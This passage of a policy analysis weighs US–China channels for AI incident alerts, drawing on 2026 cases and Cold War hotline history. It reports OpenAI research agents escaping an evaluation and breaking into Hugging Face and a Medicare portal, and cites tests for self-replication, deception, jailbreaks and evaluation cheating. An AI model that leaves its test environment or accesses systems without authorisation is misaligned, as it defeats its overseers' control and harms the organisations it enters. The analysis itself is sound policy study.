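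These delays also expose a gap in the break-even formula, which assumes that the government responsible learns what has happened in time to call. If that is true in only one crisis out of ten, the effectiveness needed to break even on the base figures rises from 0.7% to 6.7%. Two incidents are too few to estimate the real share, and companies might notice a destructive agent sooner than one that quietly reads statistics. Still, the government responsible did not know about either incident while the agents were active.

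### What companies must report

The United States has had only partial substitutes for the federal reporting duty that Lee and Hedlin found missing. When Ruhl proposed his hotline in 2024, he could cite an executive order that required companies to warn the government about major training runs, but Trump revoked that order in January 2025. Trump's June 2026 order set up a process for evaluating models' cyber capabilities, but the Asia Society describes the process as voluntary and incomplete. A state can impose a reporting duty, as California has, but the reports go to a state office and still have to reach Washington.

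China has planned for AI emergencies but has not settled who must report them. Its 2025 National Emergency Response Plan lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes, cyberattacks and epidemics, according to Elmgren and Koh, but they consider incident reporting underdeveloped in both China and the United States.

A legal deadline would shorten the delay. If OpenAI had been required to report the Medicare breach within three days of recording it, the news would have come out by 15 August instead of 10 September. That is still eight weeks after the breach, because a deadline can only start when the company finds out. Australia is considering mandatory reporting of AI-related cyber incidents, and Kwon said OpenAI would support such rules there and in other countries. This makes industry resistance a weaker excuse for leaving them out.

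Triolo wants reporting rules in place first, but Elmgren and Koh would start on the channel at once, since mature rules may take too long. The Hugging Face case supports starting at once, because the victim knew about the attack more than a week before the company responsible did. A channel could have carried the victim's question even without reporting rules.

### If the victim had been Chinese

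If the agents had broken into a similar Chinese platform on the same dates, its engineers would have known from about 11 July that an autonomous system was attacking them, and they would probably have told the authorities, as Hugging Face did. Beijing might reasonably have suspected the United States, which leads in the technology. Washington would have known nothing about the attack until 20 July. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* cites Christopher LaRoche, who wrote in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that it was unclear how either government would assure the other in such a case that "a deliberate attack was not underway".

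EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reports that Bessent wants each side to be able to send prompt warnings about serious incidents involving its own models. That arrangement works only if the company knows what its models have done. In July, it would have been more useful for Beijing to ask whether an American laboratory was running a test that had gone wrong.

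OpenAI took four days after its first contact with Hugging Face, from 16 to 20 July, to realise that it was responsible. If a question from China had reached OpenAI on 13 July and the search had taken as long, Beijing would have had its answer on the 17th, three days before OpenAI actually found out. A question on the 11th might have led OpenAI to switch the agents off during the attack, but only if the search had been much faster. This is conjecture, and it assumes that Beijing would have been willing to reveal what it had detected and that American officials would have asked every large laboratory.

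How well the exchange went would depend on the kind of channel. Ruhl models his proposal on the 1963 Moscow–Washington hotline and a 1971 agreement that the two superpowers would notify each other of nuclear weapons accidents. His AI version could be a new line or an agreement to discuss AI incidents on existing ones, and it could include advance notice of major training runs and new military systems. Advance notice would probably not have helped in July, because OpenAI described the source of the attack as an internal evaluation and did not expect the agents to leave the test environment. Xi could have called Trump, who could truthfully have said that he had ordered no attack and did not know who was responsible. Such a call might restrain a government that was preparing to retaliate. But a call between presidents would be out of proportion to an intrusion into one company's datasets, and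 could make the incident look more serious than it was.

Elmgren and Koh's notification channel is better suited to an incident of this size. In one version of their proposal, the State Department would run the American end with technical support from CAISI, and the Chinese foreign ministry would run the other end with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's main AI regulator. CAISI has testing agreements with the leading American laboratories, so its staff would know whom to ask, and the Chinese officials would already know CAISI's staff from routine exchanges. A question from China could plausibly reach OpenAI's security team the same day.

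But Elmgren and Koh's rules would cause difficulty in this case, because they would keep attribution off the channel and send clearly hostile acts by a state elsewhere. In July, Beijing would have most wanted to know who was behind the attack, and until the 20th nobody could have told it whether the act was hostile. The ban on attribution makes sense for keeping accusations off the channel, but it should not stop a government from identifying one of its own companies as the source, because that is an admission and helps to calm the other side.

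Godek and Elmgren propose a standing dialogue, modelled partly on the two militaries' maritime safety talks. A coordinating group would oversee subgroups that include technical officials, cybersecurity specialists and company representatives. The dialogue would not have been in session on Saturday 11 July, so during the attack it could have helped only through notification procedures agreed beforehand. Afterwards it would have been more useful than a hotline, because Hugging Face and OpenAI kept revising their accounts for at least two weeks, and Chinese officials could have questioned the changes in a joint review. Including companies is also a good idea, since OpenAI and Hugging Face solved the mystery in a single direct exchange, without any government.

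The most modest design appeared on 14 July, the day after the attack ended. In *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) propose regular meetings where government experts would compare ways of testing models and reducing risks, without bargaining. They add that the two sides might also promise to contact each other between meetings if something urgent happens. They consider Triolo's idea of a crisis mechanism with agreed red lines too ambitious for now. Under their plan, a Chinese expert could have written in July to an American expert who understood the message. That would have been better than writing to a public inbox, but the American expert would have had no authority to make a laboratory search its records, and no one would have had to reply over the weekend.

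### Which incidents would count

A channel that could have handled the July break-in might still have gone unused if the incident fell below its threshold. The proposals would have led to very different responses to the two incidents of 2026.

| Proposed threshold | Hugging Face | Medicare portal |
|---|---|---|
| Triolo: an agent gains unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources | Alert | Alert |
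| Chan: serious physical or economic harm | Probably no alert | No alert |
| Elmgren and Koh: danger to life or property that calls for an urgent, large-scale response | Probably no alert | No alert |
| US proposal of September: a possible threat to national security | Arguable | Arguable |

The wording of the US proposal, as reported in ABC News' *Bessent: US proposes AI incident alert system in talks with China* (2026), leaves the most room for disagreement, because a government that dislikes admitting mistakes can usually persuade itself that a small intrusion threatens nobody's security. Australian officials rated their own breach as low in impact, yet ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* reports that their prime minister complained personally to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. A threshold based on damage therefore tends to understate how seriously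 a government takes an intrusion into its own systems.

Both cases would have met Triolo's threshold, but so would many others. By October, OpenAI had informed more than 100 organisations worldwide about incidents involving its agents. If the US and China notified each other of even a small share of such cases each year, a serious warning could be overlooked among the minor ones.

Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution separates accidents and unexpected behaviour during AI research from deliberate attacks using AI. She also says the leaders of both countries should hear quickly about an incident affecting nuclear command systems or similarly critical infrastructure. Both OpenAI cases were accidents during research, but a victim could not have known that while the agents were active, so officials could not have used her distinction to decide whether to send the first message. Her test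 for involving leaders is easier to apply early, because engineers usually know which system is under attack before they know who is attacking it.

Triolo's and Sisson's suggestions could work together. Technical staff would exchange notices about any unauthorised access, and leaders would hear about an incident only if the affected system was critical. Elmgren and Koh also envisage tiered use, with three levels. Tiers would make it easier for a government to report a minor incident, since a notice to a technical desk is less embarrassing than a call to a president.

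### What an alert could and could not stop

An alert is most useful to a victim who has not noticed anything. Kwon agreed that Services Australia might never have discovered the Medicare breach if OpenAI had not written to it. During the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI's models also used four accounts on four other online services, and OpenAI said it would continue to notify service owners directly. A company that receives such a notice can change its passwords, block the addresses the agents used and repair the weakness that let them in. If an attack is still under way, a hospital or power company can disconnect the affected machines. Companies that are willing to talk to each other can do this without an intergovernmental channel, but a Chinese company might reasonably hesitate to change its systems on the advice of an American laboratory whose models had just hacked it.

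A channel is most useful when the victim's government is considering its own response. An army that has raised its alert level because of a suspected cyberattack can lower it without understanding the technical details if it believes the explanation. Companies cannot give that assurance on behalf of the US government.

The country where the system runs can often do more to stop an attack than the country under attack. After the July incident, OpenAI deactivated the unreleased research model involved. As long as a model runs only on its developer's computers, the developer can end the danger within minutes of receiving a message, so a channel needs to carry questions and requests as well as warnings.

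That option disappears once a system has copied itself to machines elsewhere. The two governments could still exchange descriptions of the program, search their own networks and order data centres to shut down infected computers. Neither could give such orders in a third country, and a channel between the two would not include the governments that could. The same problem arises with theft, one of the cases that Elmgren and Koh want their channel to cover. If criminals steal a model's weights, the files that contain what it has learned, Beijing can learn from an alert what to look for, but the alert does not remove copies that have already spread.

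Speed would matter far more in such a case than it did with Medicare. Hugging Face recovered traces of about 17,600 actions by the agents over four and a half days, or more than 160 an hour. At that pace, a runaway system would have taken nearly 6,000 actions while OpenAI's email lay unread in Australia.

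## Technical contact between American and Chinese AI safety bodies

CAISI and CnAISDA are the obvious partners for technical contact, but they have little in common beyond their work on AI safety. By the end of November 2026, neither government had announced regular contact between the two bodies.

### CAISI's mandate and its troubles

The Biden administration created CAISI in 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute, part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement agency. The Trump administration has since renamed CAISI twice, most recently as the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

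NIST describes its Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) as the AI industry's "primary point of contact" in the US government for testing and joint research. According to SSTI, an American non-profit that follows science policy, CAISI's tasks include making voluntary agreements with developers and running unclassified tests for AI abilities that could threaten national security. CAISI first signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic, and NIST later announced others with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Because the agreements are voluntary, CAISI can ask a company to search for a runaway agent but cannot order it to.

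CAISI's position within the government is also insecure. In June 2026 a House committee advanced a bill to give it a basis in law (Roll Call, *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science*, 2026). Until Congress passes such a bill, the administration can reorganise the centre largely as it likes. In April the administration hired a director and fired him within days. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months (Bennet, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*, 2026). Arvind Raman, who runs NIST, has been acting director since.

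*Staff at the US center for AI safety* (ABC News, 2026), an Associated Press report from November, puts the centre's budget at $10 million a year, while Lee and Hedlin put it at $15 million. Both figures are below the $20 million cost of the channel in the break-even calculation.

The White House has meanwhile taken more control. In October it planned to move three senior CAISI officials into its own offices, where they would report to the president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, and the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, according to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*. This could help in a crisis, because a tester who spots something alarming would be closer to people who can act on it. But critics told the Associated Press that the White House might alter or mute the centre's findings to suit the industry. Chinese officials could have the same doubt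 about a technical explanation from the president's staff.

### CnAISDA and the Shanghai tests

CnAISDA debuted alongside the Paris AI summit in February 2025. It is a network of existing institutions, including Tsinghua University, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and a research institute under China's industry ministry. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute*, a 2025 study by Scott Singer, Karson Elmgren and Oliver Guest for the Carnegie Endowment, found that CnAISDA's main role was to represent China in international discussions.

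The network has official backing, and the state funds or supervises most of its members, so it is less independent of the government than a Western campaign group is. Regulators such as the Cyberspace Administration of China can inspect a company's models or demand its records, but the network has no known legal power to do so.

The Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed research institute, has much of the network's testing expertise. Its 2025 report, *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, tested Chinese and foreign models for seven dangers: hacking, help with biological and chemical weapons, manipulation of people, deception, self-replication, collusion between AI systems, and AI research that escapes human control. The report used a "yellow line" as an early warning and a "red line" for intolerable risk.

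No model crossed a red line. Most models crossed the yellow line for manipulation, and some reasoning models crossed it for self-replication or deception. No model crossed it for hacking or uncontrolled AI research. The researchers could not rule out that most models had crossed it for biology and chemistry.

Singer (2026), in *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation*, takes this work as a sign that concern about extreme risks is no longer one-sided. He notes that Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark found the results similar to Anthropic's. Clark's remark is encouraging, but it is much weaker evidence than a joint test in which both sides examine the same model in the same way. The reassuring result on hacking is also out of date, since the laboratory published it a year before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face.

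### Who would answer a call

CAISI is a government office with a few staff and agreements with the leading American developers. CnAISDA has distinguished members but no operational role in an emergency. If CAISI called CnAISDA at night about an escaped agent, it might reach a professor who understood the problem but then had to find someone in a ministry. If CnAISDA called CAISI, it would reach a government employee who depends on a company's goodwill and perhaps needs the White House's permission to reply.

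Elmgren and Koh's proposal for a notification channel names the Cyberspace Administration, not CnAISDA, as technical support for the Chinese foreign ministry, perhaps because the Cyberspace Administration can give Chinese companies orders. But CAISI's natural partner for comparing test methods is the Shanghai AI Laboratory. No single Chinese body matches CAISI in both roles, so it would be sensible for CAISI to have one contact for emergencies and another for research.

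A similar mismatch contributed to the failure at Geneva, where, according to Singer, American technical experts faced Chinese foreign policy experts. In July 2026 MacCarthy and Schonander reported a rumour that China might send Cai Qi, one of the Communist Party's most senior leaders, to the new talks. They advised Washington to send someone of equal rank along with qualified technical staff. Cai Qi could get a Chinese laboratory to cooperate, but he too would need engineers with him to explain how its models behave.

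### The contact there has been

The International Network of AI Safety Institutes, the official forum for these bodies, doesn't include China. It began work in November 2024 with ten members, including the United States, Britain, Japan and Singapore. Its purpose is to share research and develop common ways of testing advanced models, so Chinese testers miss the regular practice its members get.

Singapore has provided a partial substitute. In April 2025 it hosted more than 100 researchers from 11 countries, including some from the leading American companies and Tsinghua. They produced the *Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, which divides the field into assessing risks, building trustworthy systems, and controlling systems after deployment. It argues that competitors can gain from sharing some safety research, much as rival aircraft makers do. The document gives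 American and Chinese researchers an agreed list of problems, though it doesn't commit any government to act.

Most other contact takes place in "Track II" meetings, which are unofficial talks between experts. Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety organisation, counts 12 such dialogues between China and the West, according to Jay Kimmel, a former US diplomat. These meetings let participants test ideas that officials cannot yet propose, and meet before they need each other's help, as some American and Chinese scientists did before COVID-19.

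In April 2026, Steven Kelly, Mark Beall and Karson Elmgren spent six days in Shanghai and Beijing on a visit by the Institute for Security and Technology to discuss loss of control over AI. The trip was unofficial, but two of the visitors had held US government posts. Kelly, a retired FBI agent, served on the National Security Council staff, and Beall directed AI strategy at a Pentagon centre. They spoke at Fudan University's Shanghai Forum and at the China and Globalization Forum in Beijing. Beall drew on Western and Confucian thought to argue for restraint, and Elmgren explained how developers can use layers of monitoring, including other AI systems, to supervise models too complex for people to check alone.

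Kelly and colleagues also met privately with officials and company representatives, and returned convinced that there was a basis for structured dialogue. Their account doesn't name these people or report any agreement, so it is better evidence that Chinese experts will listen than that the two governments will cooperate.

People who have negotiated with China expect less from government talks than people in Track II or AI safety work do. Kimmel asked seven former US officials and six people from Track II or AI safety work to rate twelve possible topics for such talks. Both groups thought most topics were valuable, but the former officials gave only two a better than even chance of productive talks: nuclear risk, and using new AI models to find and fix security holes in open-source software. The other group was more hopeful about nearly every topic. The sample is very small and drawn from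 Kimmel's professional network, and the more hopeful group may know the technical subjects better. But the former officials have watched many dialogues fail, so their doubts deserve some weight.

By the end of November, neither government had announced the start of the exchange of testing practices that Bessent expected. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reported no major breakthrough, but said the Chinese account of the Shenzhen summit promised more cooperation on AI.

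### American tests of Chinese models

CAISI also tests Chinese models without China's cooperation. In 2025 the Commerce Department instructed it to assess "adversary" AI systems and look for back doors and foreign influence in them. So the office Washington would most naturally ask to build trust with Chinese testers also has the job of criticizing Chinese products.

In September 2025 CAISI published an evaluation of models from DeepSeek, a leading Chinese developer. Agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times as likely as those built on leading American models to follow malicious instructions planted by an attacker. When testers used a common trick to bypass its safeguards, the model complied with 94% of plainly harmful requests, compared with 8% for the American models. CAISI also counted how often the models repeated Communist Party narratives. Howard Lutnick,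 the US Commerce Secretary, presented the results as proof of American superiority and a warning against relying on foreign AI. CAISI tested a newer model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, in April 2026, according to NIST.

The security findings could be useful to DeepSeek, which has good reason to fix the weaknesses. But the department published them alongside a count of political statements and let a cabinet secretary use them as advertising, which made them easy for Beijing to dismiss. Cai Cuihong's objection to assessment rules that Washington writes alone also applies to them. If CAISI sent its security findings to Chinese developers before publication, as researchers commonly do with software flaws, it could keep testing and still give the Chinese a reason to talk.

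The two sides also have unequal access to each other's models. Almost all Chinese models are open source, as MacCarthy and Schonander point out, so CAISI can test them freely. The best American models are closed, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused a Chinese think tank's request for access to Mythos. MacCarthy and Schonander would keep such access off the agenda because it is politically impossible in Washington. Because of this imbalance, China would probably learn more than the United States from an equal exchange of test results. The United States has more to learn about models that Chinese companies have not yet released and about how those companies supervise their own agents.

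### What could be exchanged, by risk of leakage

The danger of an exchange depends heavily on how much detail it includes.

| Material | Example | What a rival could gain | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Definitions and incident formats | A standard form for naming the model and the systems it entered | Almost nothing | Very low |
| Test methods | How to organise a team that tries to make a model misbehave | Better tests, and some ways to draw out hidden abilities | Low to moderate |
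| Test results | Whether a model can help a novice make a pathogen | Knowledge of a rival's strengths and weaknesses | Moderate, rising with detail |
| Details of vulnerabilities | An unrepaired flaw in widely used software | A working attack | High until someone repairs the flaw |
| Safeguards | How a filter recognises dangerous requests | Ways to evade the filter | Low in outline, high in detail |

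An incident channel needs only the first row to begin work. For the wider dialogue, Singer would start with test methods, including how best to organise "red teams", which provoke a model into misbehaving. He would not share the prompts that testers use to extract sensitive data, or the specialist knowledge that developers feed into models in fields such as biology. MacCarthy and Schonander would go further and discuss safeguards, including alignment (making a model do what its users intend) and ways to confine a model to a safe environment.

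Software vulnerabilities are the hardest to handle, even though Kimmel's former officials saw a chance of progress there. Both countries depend on the same open-source programs, so a fix protects both. But since 2021 China has required makers of network products to report flaws to its industry ministry within 48 hours, and American critics suspect that Chinese intelligence services use the reports. American agencies also keep some flaws secret for their own operations. It is safer to tell the software's maintainers first, and the other government when a fix is ready.

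### When safety knowledge improves capability

The main objection to technical exchange is that much safety knowledge also makes AI more powerful. The best-known example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which uses people's ratings of a model's answers to train it towards the answers they prefer. Researchers worried about safety helped develop the method, which then did much to turn language models into commercial products. In 2022 OpenAI reported that people preferred the answers of a model trained this way to those of the original GPT-3, which was more than 100 times larger.

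Safety testing can also help developers build more capable models. Testers must get the best performance out of a model to learn whether it can do something dangerous, and others can use the same techniques to improve a model's performance. Detailed transcripts of a strong model's answers can serve as training data for a weaker one. American companies already complain that Chinese developers copy their models in this way.

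Advocates of exchange can reply that much of this knowledge is public. The Shanghai laboratory published its tests, and NIST's *CAISI Research Blog* describes what CAISI has learned about how models cheat in evaluations and about security from competitions between attackers. An official meeting on the same material would leak very little. This reply works well for published methods, but private talks are most valuable when they go beyond them.

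A better argument is that the United States benefits when Chinese systems are easier to control. A Chinese agent that reliably obeys its operators is more useful to China, but it is also less likely to enter an American hospital's network without being told to. Whether sharing a technique is worthwhile depends on how much capability it adds and how soon Chinese researchers would have found it themselves. Sharing looks worthwhile for a method of detecting when an agent has left its test environment, but probably not for a general training technique that makes models much more capable.

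*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025), by Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, examines these risks by field of research. It concludes that shared protocols and ways of verifying claims about AI systems may be suitable for cooperation. In another possible compromise, each government would test its own models by an agreed method and report only whether they crossed a threshold. This would depend on verification, because at present neither side could check the other's report.

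Singer also wants the US government to consult AI companies so that officials don't accidentally give away trade secrets. Companies know best what is sensitive, but they also have a commercial reason to call almost everything sensitive, so officials would have to make the final decision.

### The precedent of locks on nuclear weapons

The United States faced a similar problem in the early 1960s with permissive action links, locks that keep a nuclear weapon from detonating until someone enters the right code. American officials wanted them mainly because many US weapons in Europe were within reach of allied forces. Members of Congress who toured the bases in 1960 had seen allied aircraft loaded with American nuclear bombs and guarded by a lone American sentry. In June 1962 President John F. Kennedy ordered locks for the weapons in Europe.

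An unauthorised Soviet nuclear launch would have killed Americans, so Washington had an interest in locks that prevented unauthorised use of Soviet weapons as well as its own. In December 1962 John McNaughton, the Pentagon's general counsel, said in a public speech in Ann Arbor, Michigan, that the United States was fitting such locks and explained why it thought them worth the expense. He did so partly in the hope that Moscow would take similar steps.

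Washington kept the designs secret, including the circuits and the way the lock connected to the warhead. Those details could have shown Soviet engineers how American weapons worked or helped a thief defeat the lock. Soviet engineers did not need them, since they could design a coded switch themselves once they knew the idea was practical. The Soviet Union later installed its own devices, but the American speech may have had little to do with this, because Soviet leaders had their own reasons to fear disobedient officers.

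Many AI safeguards could also be shared as ideas without their designs. An American official could explain that a laboratory uses a second model to watch its agents and cut off their network access when they misbehave, without handing over the monitor or the data used to train it. In *Keep Your Enemies Safer* (2024), a study of nuclear safety assistance between rivals, the political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues that complex safety technologies are harder to share than simple ones because the recipient may need close help from the engineers who built them. A monitor for AI agents is closer to the complex kind and needs frequent revision as the agents improve, so describing the idea in one speech would not be enough.

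The comparison with bomb locks is weakest for methods like learning from human feedback, which can make an AI system more capable in general. A lock does not make a bomb more destructive, though it can have an indirect military benefit, since a government that trusts its controls may spread its weapons more widely.

McNaughton's speech also did not depend on a response from Moscow. CAISI could likewise share many of its methods with Chinese testers by publishing them. It has done so before, but the Associated Press reported in November that the centre had stopped publishing its research, and members of Congress had been asking why since August.

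## The Moscow–Washington hotline, 1963–1991

Ruhl modelled his AI hotline partly on the link that Washington and Moscow opened in 1963. The records of that link are unusually good for the Arab–Israeli war of June 1967, often giving the minute a message left one capital and the minute it reached the other. They show that the link was fast and that both leaders answered it, but it is much harder to tell whether the link ever prevented a war.

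### The delays of October 1962

During the Cuban missile crisis, President John F. Kennedy and the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, communicated mainly through their embassies. On 26 October 1962 Khrushchev sent Kennedy a long letter that suggested a way to end the crisis. The US embassy in Moscow had to translate and encrypt the letter before telegraphing it to Washington in sections, and it took almost twelve hours to arrive in full. The next morning, before Kennedy had replied, Khrushchev also demanded that the United States remove its missiles from Turkey. In Washington, the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, relied on a Western Union messenger who collected his coded telegrams by bicycle. By 28 October Khrushchev was in such a hurry that he announced on Moscow radio that he would withdraw his missiles.

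Miller (2020), in *Nuclear Hotlines*, calls the two governments' inability to communicate a "glaring deficiency" that the crisis exposed. According to Simon and Simon (2017), in *The Soviet Use of the Moscow-Washington Hotline in the Six-Day War*, the economist Thomas Schelling and a magazine editor, Jess Gorkin, had already suggested to American officials in 1958 that the two governments set up a direct link. Both governments included one in their disarmament proposals in early 1962, but the negotiations stalled until after the crisis. The United States made a formal proposal in December, and the two countries signed an agreement in Geneva on 20 June 1963.

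The hotline opened on 30 August 1963, ten weeks after the two governments signed the agreement. At the end of November 2026 the AI incident channel was about nine weeks old, so it was not yet late by this standard. But the governments in 1963 had already settled the cable route, the machines and the supply of codes when they signed.

### Why the hotline was not a telephone

Under the *Memorandum of Understanding Regarding the Establishment of a Direct Communications Link* (1963), the United States and the Soviet Union installed teletype machines, which print messages typed at the other end of a line. The red telephone is a myth, although the Center for American Progress borrowed the image for its "AI red phone". The main circuit ran by cable from Washington through London, Copenhagen, Stockholm and Helsinki to Moscow, with a radio circuit through Tangier as a reserve. Each side wrote in its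 own language, so the Americans supplied Latin-alphabet machines and the Soviets supplied Cyrillic ones.

The machines encrypted each message with a tape of random characters that operators used only once. This method is unbreakable if the tapes stay secret. It was also already widely known, so neither government had to reveal its own ciphers. Each country delivered the tapes for decoding its messages through its embassy in the other country.

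The original proposal was for a telephone, but officials feared that a conversation could make a crisis worse. Simon and Simon explain that a leader might lose his temper, phrase something badly or decide too quickly, and an interpreter might make a mistake. A written message gave both sides time to think about their words.

Operators tested the line every hour with literary passages and other harmless texts. A bulldozer in Denmark once cut the cable, and a farmer in Finland once ploughed it up. In 1971 the two countries agreed to add satellite circuits, which entered service in 1978. The *Annex to the Agreement Between the United States of America* and the Soviet Union required them to keep the old circuits running until the new ones worked. The *Agreement to Expand the U.S.-USSR Direct Communications Link* (1984) added fax machines, which were faster than teletype and could send maps and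 charts.

### The first use, June 1967

The hotline carried little but tests and New Year's greetings for almost four years. Neither leader used it in May 1967, when Egypt expelled UN peacekeepers from the Sinai Peninsula and closed a strait that Israel depended on. President Lyndon Johnson appealed to the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, through ordinary diplomatic channels on 28 May and received no reply. Israel attacked Egypt on 5 June, and Kosygin sent the first hotline message of the crisis that morning.

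Premier Kosygin's message reached the Pentagon at 7:59 a.m. Washington time. The defence secretary, Robert McNamara, then discovered that the line ended there and had it extended to the White House, according to The Liberty Incident's *Hot Line*. The Soviets repeatedly asked whether Johnson was at the machine. Johnson's reply began "Comrade Kosygin" because the American operators had asked their Moscow counterparts how to address the premier. Dobrynin, who was at the Moscow end, later said the Soviets had wondered whether Johnson was making fun of them. Llewellyn Thompson, the US ambassador to Moscow, told this story to Davis, a White House official, in 1968, as recorded in *Memorandum of Conversation*.

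Over six days the two governments exchanged 20 messages, nine from Moscow and eleven from Washington. One of the American messages was a copy of a telegram that the secretary of state, Dean Rusk, had sent to his Soviet counterpart. The messages were short, averaging 99 words in Russian and 167 in English.

Simon and Simon suspect that Kosygin's first message was a ploy to buy time for the Arab armies. It contained nothing urgent and mentioned only the fighting between Israel and Egypt, although Syria and Jordan were also involved by then. Kosygin had inspected the machine before the war and said he might need it soon. This suggests that someone had drafted the message in advance, but a government that expected a war could have prepared one for honest reasons too.

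On 6 June the hotline was faster than the rest of Soviet diplomacy. Johnson proposed a cease-fire with a withdrawal of forces, and Kosygin took more than eight hours to reply. In the meantime the Soviet ambassador at the United Nations accepted a cease-fire without a withdrawal, after a deputy foreign minister in Moscow called New York on an open telephone line to say that new instructions were coming. Thompson recalled that the Americans would probably have accepted a withdrawal clause and the Soviets "suffered from a communications problem".

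The same day's exchange also had a small success in ending the Soviet media's accusation that the United States had taken part in the Israeli attack. Johnson told Kosygin to check, since "you know where our carriers are". Moscow asked its ships in the Mediterranean, which confirmed that American aircraft had not joined the fighting against Egypt, and the Soviet media stopped making the accusation. But Kosygin did not tell Johnson, so American diplomats kept trying to refute a charge that Moscow had already dropped.

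### The USS Liberty

On 8 June Israeli aircraft and torpedo boats attacked an American intelligence ship, the USS *Liberty*, off the Egyptian coast and killed 34 of its crew. The US Sixth Fleet ordered aircraft to fly to its defence. This was dangerous because Soviet ships were watching the fleet and could have reported that American warplanes were heading for Egypt. The documents in Jewish Virtual Library's *Lyndon Johnson Administration* give the sequence in Washington time:

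- **9:39 a.m.** The fleet's commander authorises the pilots to use force, "including destruction as necessary", to protect the ship.
- **10:15 a.m.** A State Department official telephones the Soviet embassy to say that the aircraft are only going to investigate.
- **10:40 a.m.** The fleet orders the aircraft to return.
- **10:45 a.m.** The Pentagon receives word that Israel has admitted attacking the ship by mistake.
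- **11:17 a.m.** Johnson sends the same explanation to Kosygin by hotline.
- **12:20 p.m.** Kosygin replies that he has passed it to President Gamal Abdel Nasser of Egypt.

Thompson thought this was exactly how the line should be used, to stop a misunderstanding from starting a war, and said it had greatly impressed the Soviets. Kosygin first heard of the attack over the hotline, even though his embassy in Washington had known for an hour. He could also reach Nasser, who had broken off relations with the United States.

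Johnson's explanation was incomplete and out of date. He called the *Liberty* an "auxiliary" ship and wrote that investigation was the "sole purpose" of the flight, but the pilots had permission to fight. The fleet had recalled them 37 minutes before his message left. The recall probably limits what the exchange may have prevented, though Moscow did not know the aircraft were turning back.

### The threat of 10 June

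By 10 June Israel had beaten Egypt and Jordan and was advancing into Syria, Moscow's closest ally in the region. Kosygin warned Johnson that if the fighting did not stop within hours, the Soviet Union would take "necessary actions", "including military", and that a clash between the superpowers could lead to a "grave catastrophe". The two leaders exchanged six messages in just over three hours, according to the times in the State Department's *Six Days of War, June 5–10, 1967*.

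| Sent (Washington time) | From | Minutes since last message | Main point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8:48 a.m. | Kosygin | – | Israel must stop, or Moscow will act |
| 9:39 a.m. | Johnson | 51 | Israel has promised a cease-fire; please press Syria |
| 9:44 a.m. | Kosygin | 5 | Israel is still attacking towards Damascus |
| 10:58 a.m. | Johnson | 74 | Please confirm that you have pressed Syria |
| 11:31 a.m. | Kosygin | 33 | We have just contacted Damascus |
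| 11:58 a.m. | Johnson | 27 | A friendlier message about cooperation after the war |

Johnson received a rough translation of Kosygin's threat 17 minutes after it left Moscow. Thompson checked the Russian text to confirm that it contained the word "military". Johnson's advisers worried that too polite a reply would look like a retreat, but he sent a calm message without threats.

Johnson also made a threat outside the hotline. CIA director Richard Helms recalled that while Johnson was out of the room, McNamara suggested turning the Sixth Fleet towards the eastern Mediterranean. Helms pointed out that Soviet submarines would report the movement to Moscow at once. Johnson returned and approved it, according to Saunders's *Memorandum for the Record*. Kosygin therefore received reassurance by teletype, while his own navy would soon have warned him about the fleet.

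The fighting stopped that day, but the hotline was not the main reason. Rusk had urgently demanded a cease-fire from Israel the evening before, and Israel had promised to comply at 3 a.m., almost six hours before Kosygin's threat. The hotline let Washington tell Kosygin that the war was ending while he was deciding whether to intervene. That could have mattered a great deal if he meant his threat, but historians still disagree about whether he did.

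### From 1971 to the early 1980s

The two governments did not use the line for another four years. When Soviet troops invaded Czechoslovakia in August 1968, Dobrynin told Johnson in person. In December 1971, during the India–Pakistan war, President Richard Nixon used the hotline to press the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, to restrain India. Moscow replied the next day that it was still consulting the Indians. The Soviet embassy in Washington conveyed the more useful assurance that India did not intend to attack West Pakistan.

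On 23 October 1973, during the Arab–Israeli war, Brezhnev complained by hotline that Israel had broken a cease-fire, and Nixon replied by hotline that the United States would take responsibility for stopping Israel. Accounts of the war often confuse these messages with a more dangerous exchange that began the next evening and did not go through the hotline. In a letter, Brezhnev proposed sending Soviet and American troops to Egypt together, and warned that if Washington refused he might have to consider acting alone. Dobrynin read the letter over the telephone to Henry Kissinger, the secretary of state. Kissinger and other officials put American forces on a higher alert overnight, and early the next morning a messenger took a reply in Nixon's name to Dobrynin.

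Kissinger and Dobrynin talked constantly, so an ordinary telephone call between them was at least as fast as the hotline, and it let Kissinger ask questions. But this channel depended on the two men knowing each other well.

President Jimmy Carter used the hotline in December 1979 to demand that Brezhnev withdraw from Afghanistan. Brezhnev answered that the Afghan government had invited his troops, who stayed for nine years. Under President Ronald Reagan, the line carried messages about the crackdown in Poland and Israel's invasion of Lebanon. These messages put each side's position on record but do not seem to have had much effect.

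### When the line stayed silent

The two governments mostly did not use the hotline in the incidents that most resembled an AI malfunction. In November 1979 an American warning computer wrongly reported a massive Soviet missile attack. Officers established within minutes that a training program had caused the alarm. Brezhnev learned of it afterwards and complained to Carter through Dobrynin some days later.

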